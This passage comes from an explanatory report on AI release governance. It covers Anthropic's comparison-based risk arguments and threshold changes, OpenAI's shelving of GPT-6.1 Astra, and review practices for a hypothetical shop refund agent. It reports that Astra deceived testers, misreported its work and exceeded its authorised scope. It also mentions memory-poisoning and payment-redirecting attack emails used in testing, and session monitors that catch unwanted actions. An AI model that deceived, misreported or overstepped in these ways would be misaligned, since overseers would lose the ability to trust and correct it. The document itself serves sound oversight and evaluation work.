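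Eight months later, Anthropic argued largely by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it has no new concerning alignment properties. Arguing this way saves work, but anything Anthropic missed in Fable 5 could also undermine its conclusion about Opus 5. Comparisons can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of five releases were 20% riskier than the last, and each seemed close enough to its predecessor, the fifth would be about two and a half times as risky as the original model.

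Anthropic sometimes releases a model with different levels of safeguards instead of simply approving or rejecting it. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model released this way. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The refund agent's developer could similarly sell every shop a version with a 100-dollar limit and offer a higher limit only to shops with their own fraud team.

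A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered any model that could significantly help attackers, and now covers only models that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic describes this as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card. The new threshold is harder to cross, as thezvi says. A narrower threshold may still be justified, but the company should then report whether the model would have crossed the old one.

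Anthropic publishes a lot about its reasoning. The critic thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of the company's periodic risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition revealed alarming information that Anthropic had no duty to disclose. Readers still have to trust that the company did not leave out anything worse.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

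In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But the model did not meet the standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI therefore seems to have used something close to a gate, since the gains did not offset the failures. The model might have passed under a weighted score. The gains and the failures may have the same cause, because an agent that gives up less easily has more reason to look for a way round a limit. Jain told reporters that any decision about safety and alignment involves a trade-off, so the standard may depend more on judgement than a fixed pass mark would.

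OpenAI made the decision itself. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) calls it seemingly unilateral. He thinks it was probably right but objects to a private company making it. The accounts by Rai, NDTV Profit and Mint mention no outside reviewers taking part and give no test scores, pass mark or number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell from them how far short the model fell or whether a rival's model would have passed. OpenAI has disclosed more about some earlier releases. It says biology experts' probing formed part of its overall assessment of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and it published the results in their system cards.

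### Recording dissent

The shop's reviewers should each write down a private verdict before they discuss the refund agent, because discussion can narrow the range of opinions without adding evidence. Suppose the fraud investigator puts the chance of a serious fault at 40% and two engineers each put it at 5%. The average is about 17%, which none of them believes, so the record should include all three estimates and the reasons for them.

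Each reviewer should also state what would change their mind. For example, the investigator might agree to withdraw her objection if the agent makes no wrong payments in response to 500 emails that try to plant false notes in its memory. If the manager launches the agent before then, the same record should include the written reasons for overruling her. After a year, the shop can compare the estimates with what happened. Doing this over several reviews would also give it the track records it needs to calculate likelihood ratios.

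### Closing findings

When a developer says it has fixed a fault, someone still has to check that claim. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model that works on long tasks. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

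Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a good minimum, but the developer may have fixed only the failures it had already seen, and in this case OpenAI also judged the severity itself.

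For the refund agent, the reviewer who raised the payment finding could close it with a record like this:

| Entry | Payment finding |
|---|---|
| Fault | The payment tool accepts any bank account |
| Severity | Blocks the launch |
| Change | The tool refunds only the card that paid for the order |
| Check of the change | The original attack email and 200 new ones, written by someone who did not work on the fix, cause no theft |
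| Check for side effects | 100 genuine refunds still reach customers |
| Assumption | The agent cannot alter the card on an order |
| Closed by | The reviewer who raised the finding |

If the shop decides not to fix a fault, it should record the finding as accepted rather than closed, with the name of the person who accepted it and a date for reconsidering it.

### Triggering a new review

A closed finding is valid only while the assumption recorded with it remains true. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that it should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would each be a good reason for an update.

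Companies can combine the two approaches. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or new integrations increase the risk. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the underlying risk assessment to models used inside the company only in some cases, and only for the risk that they evade oversight.

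The shop could require a new review every six months, and sooner after a confirmed theft, a published attack on a similar agent or one of the design changes described earlier. A new greeting in the agent's replies would need only the automated tests. Because people forget to report changes, the developer could run a nightly program that compares the live settings with the recorded ones and suspends payments if the model, tools or limit no longer match.
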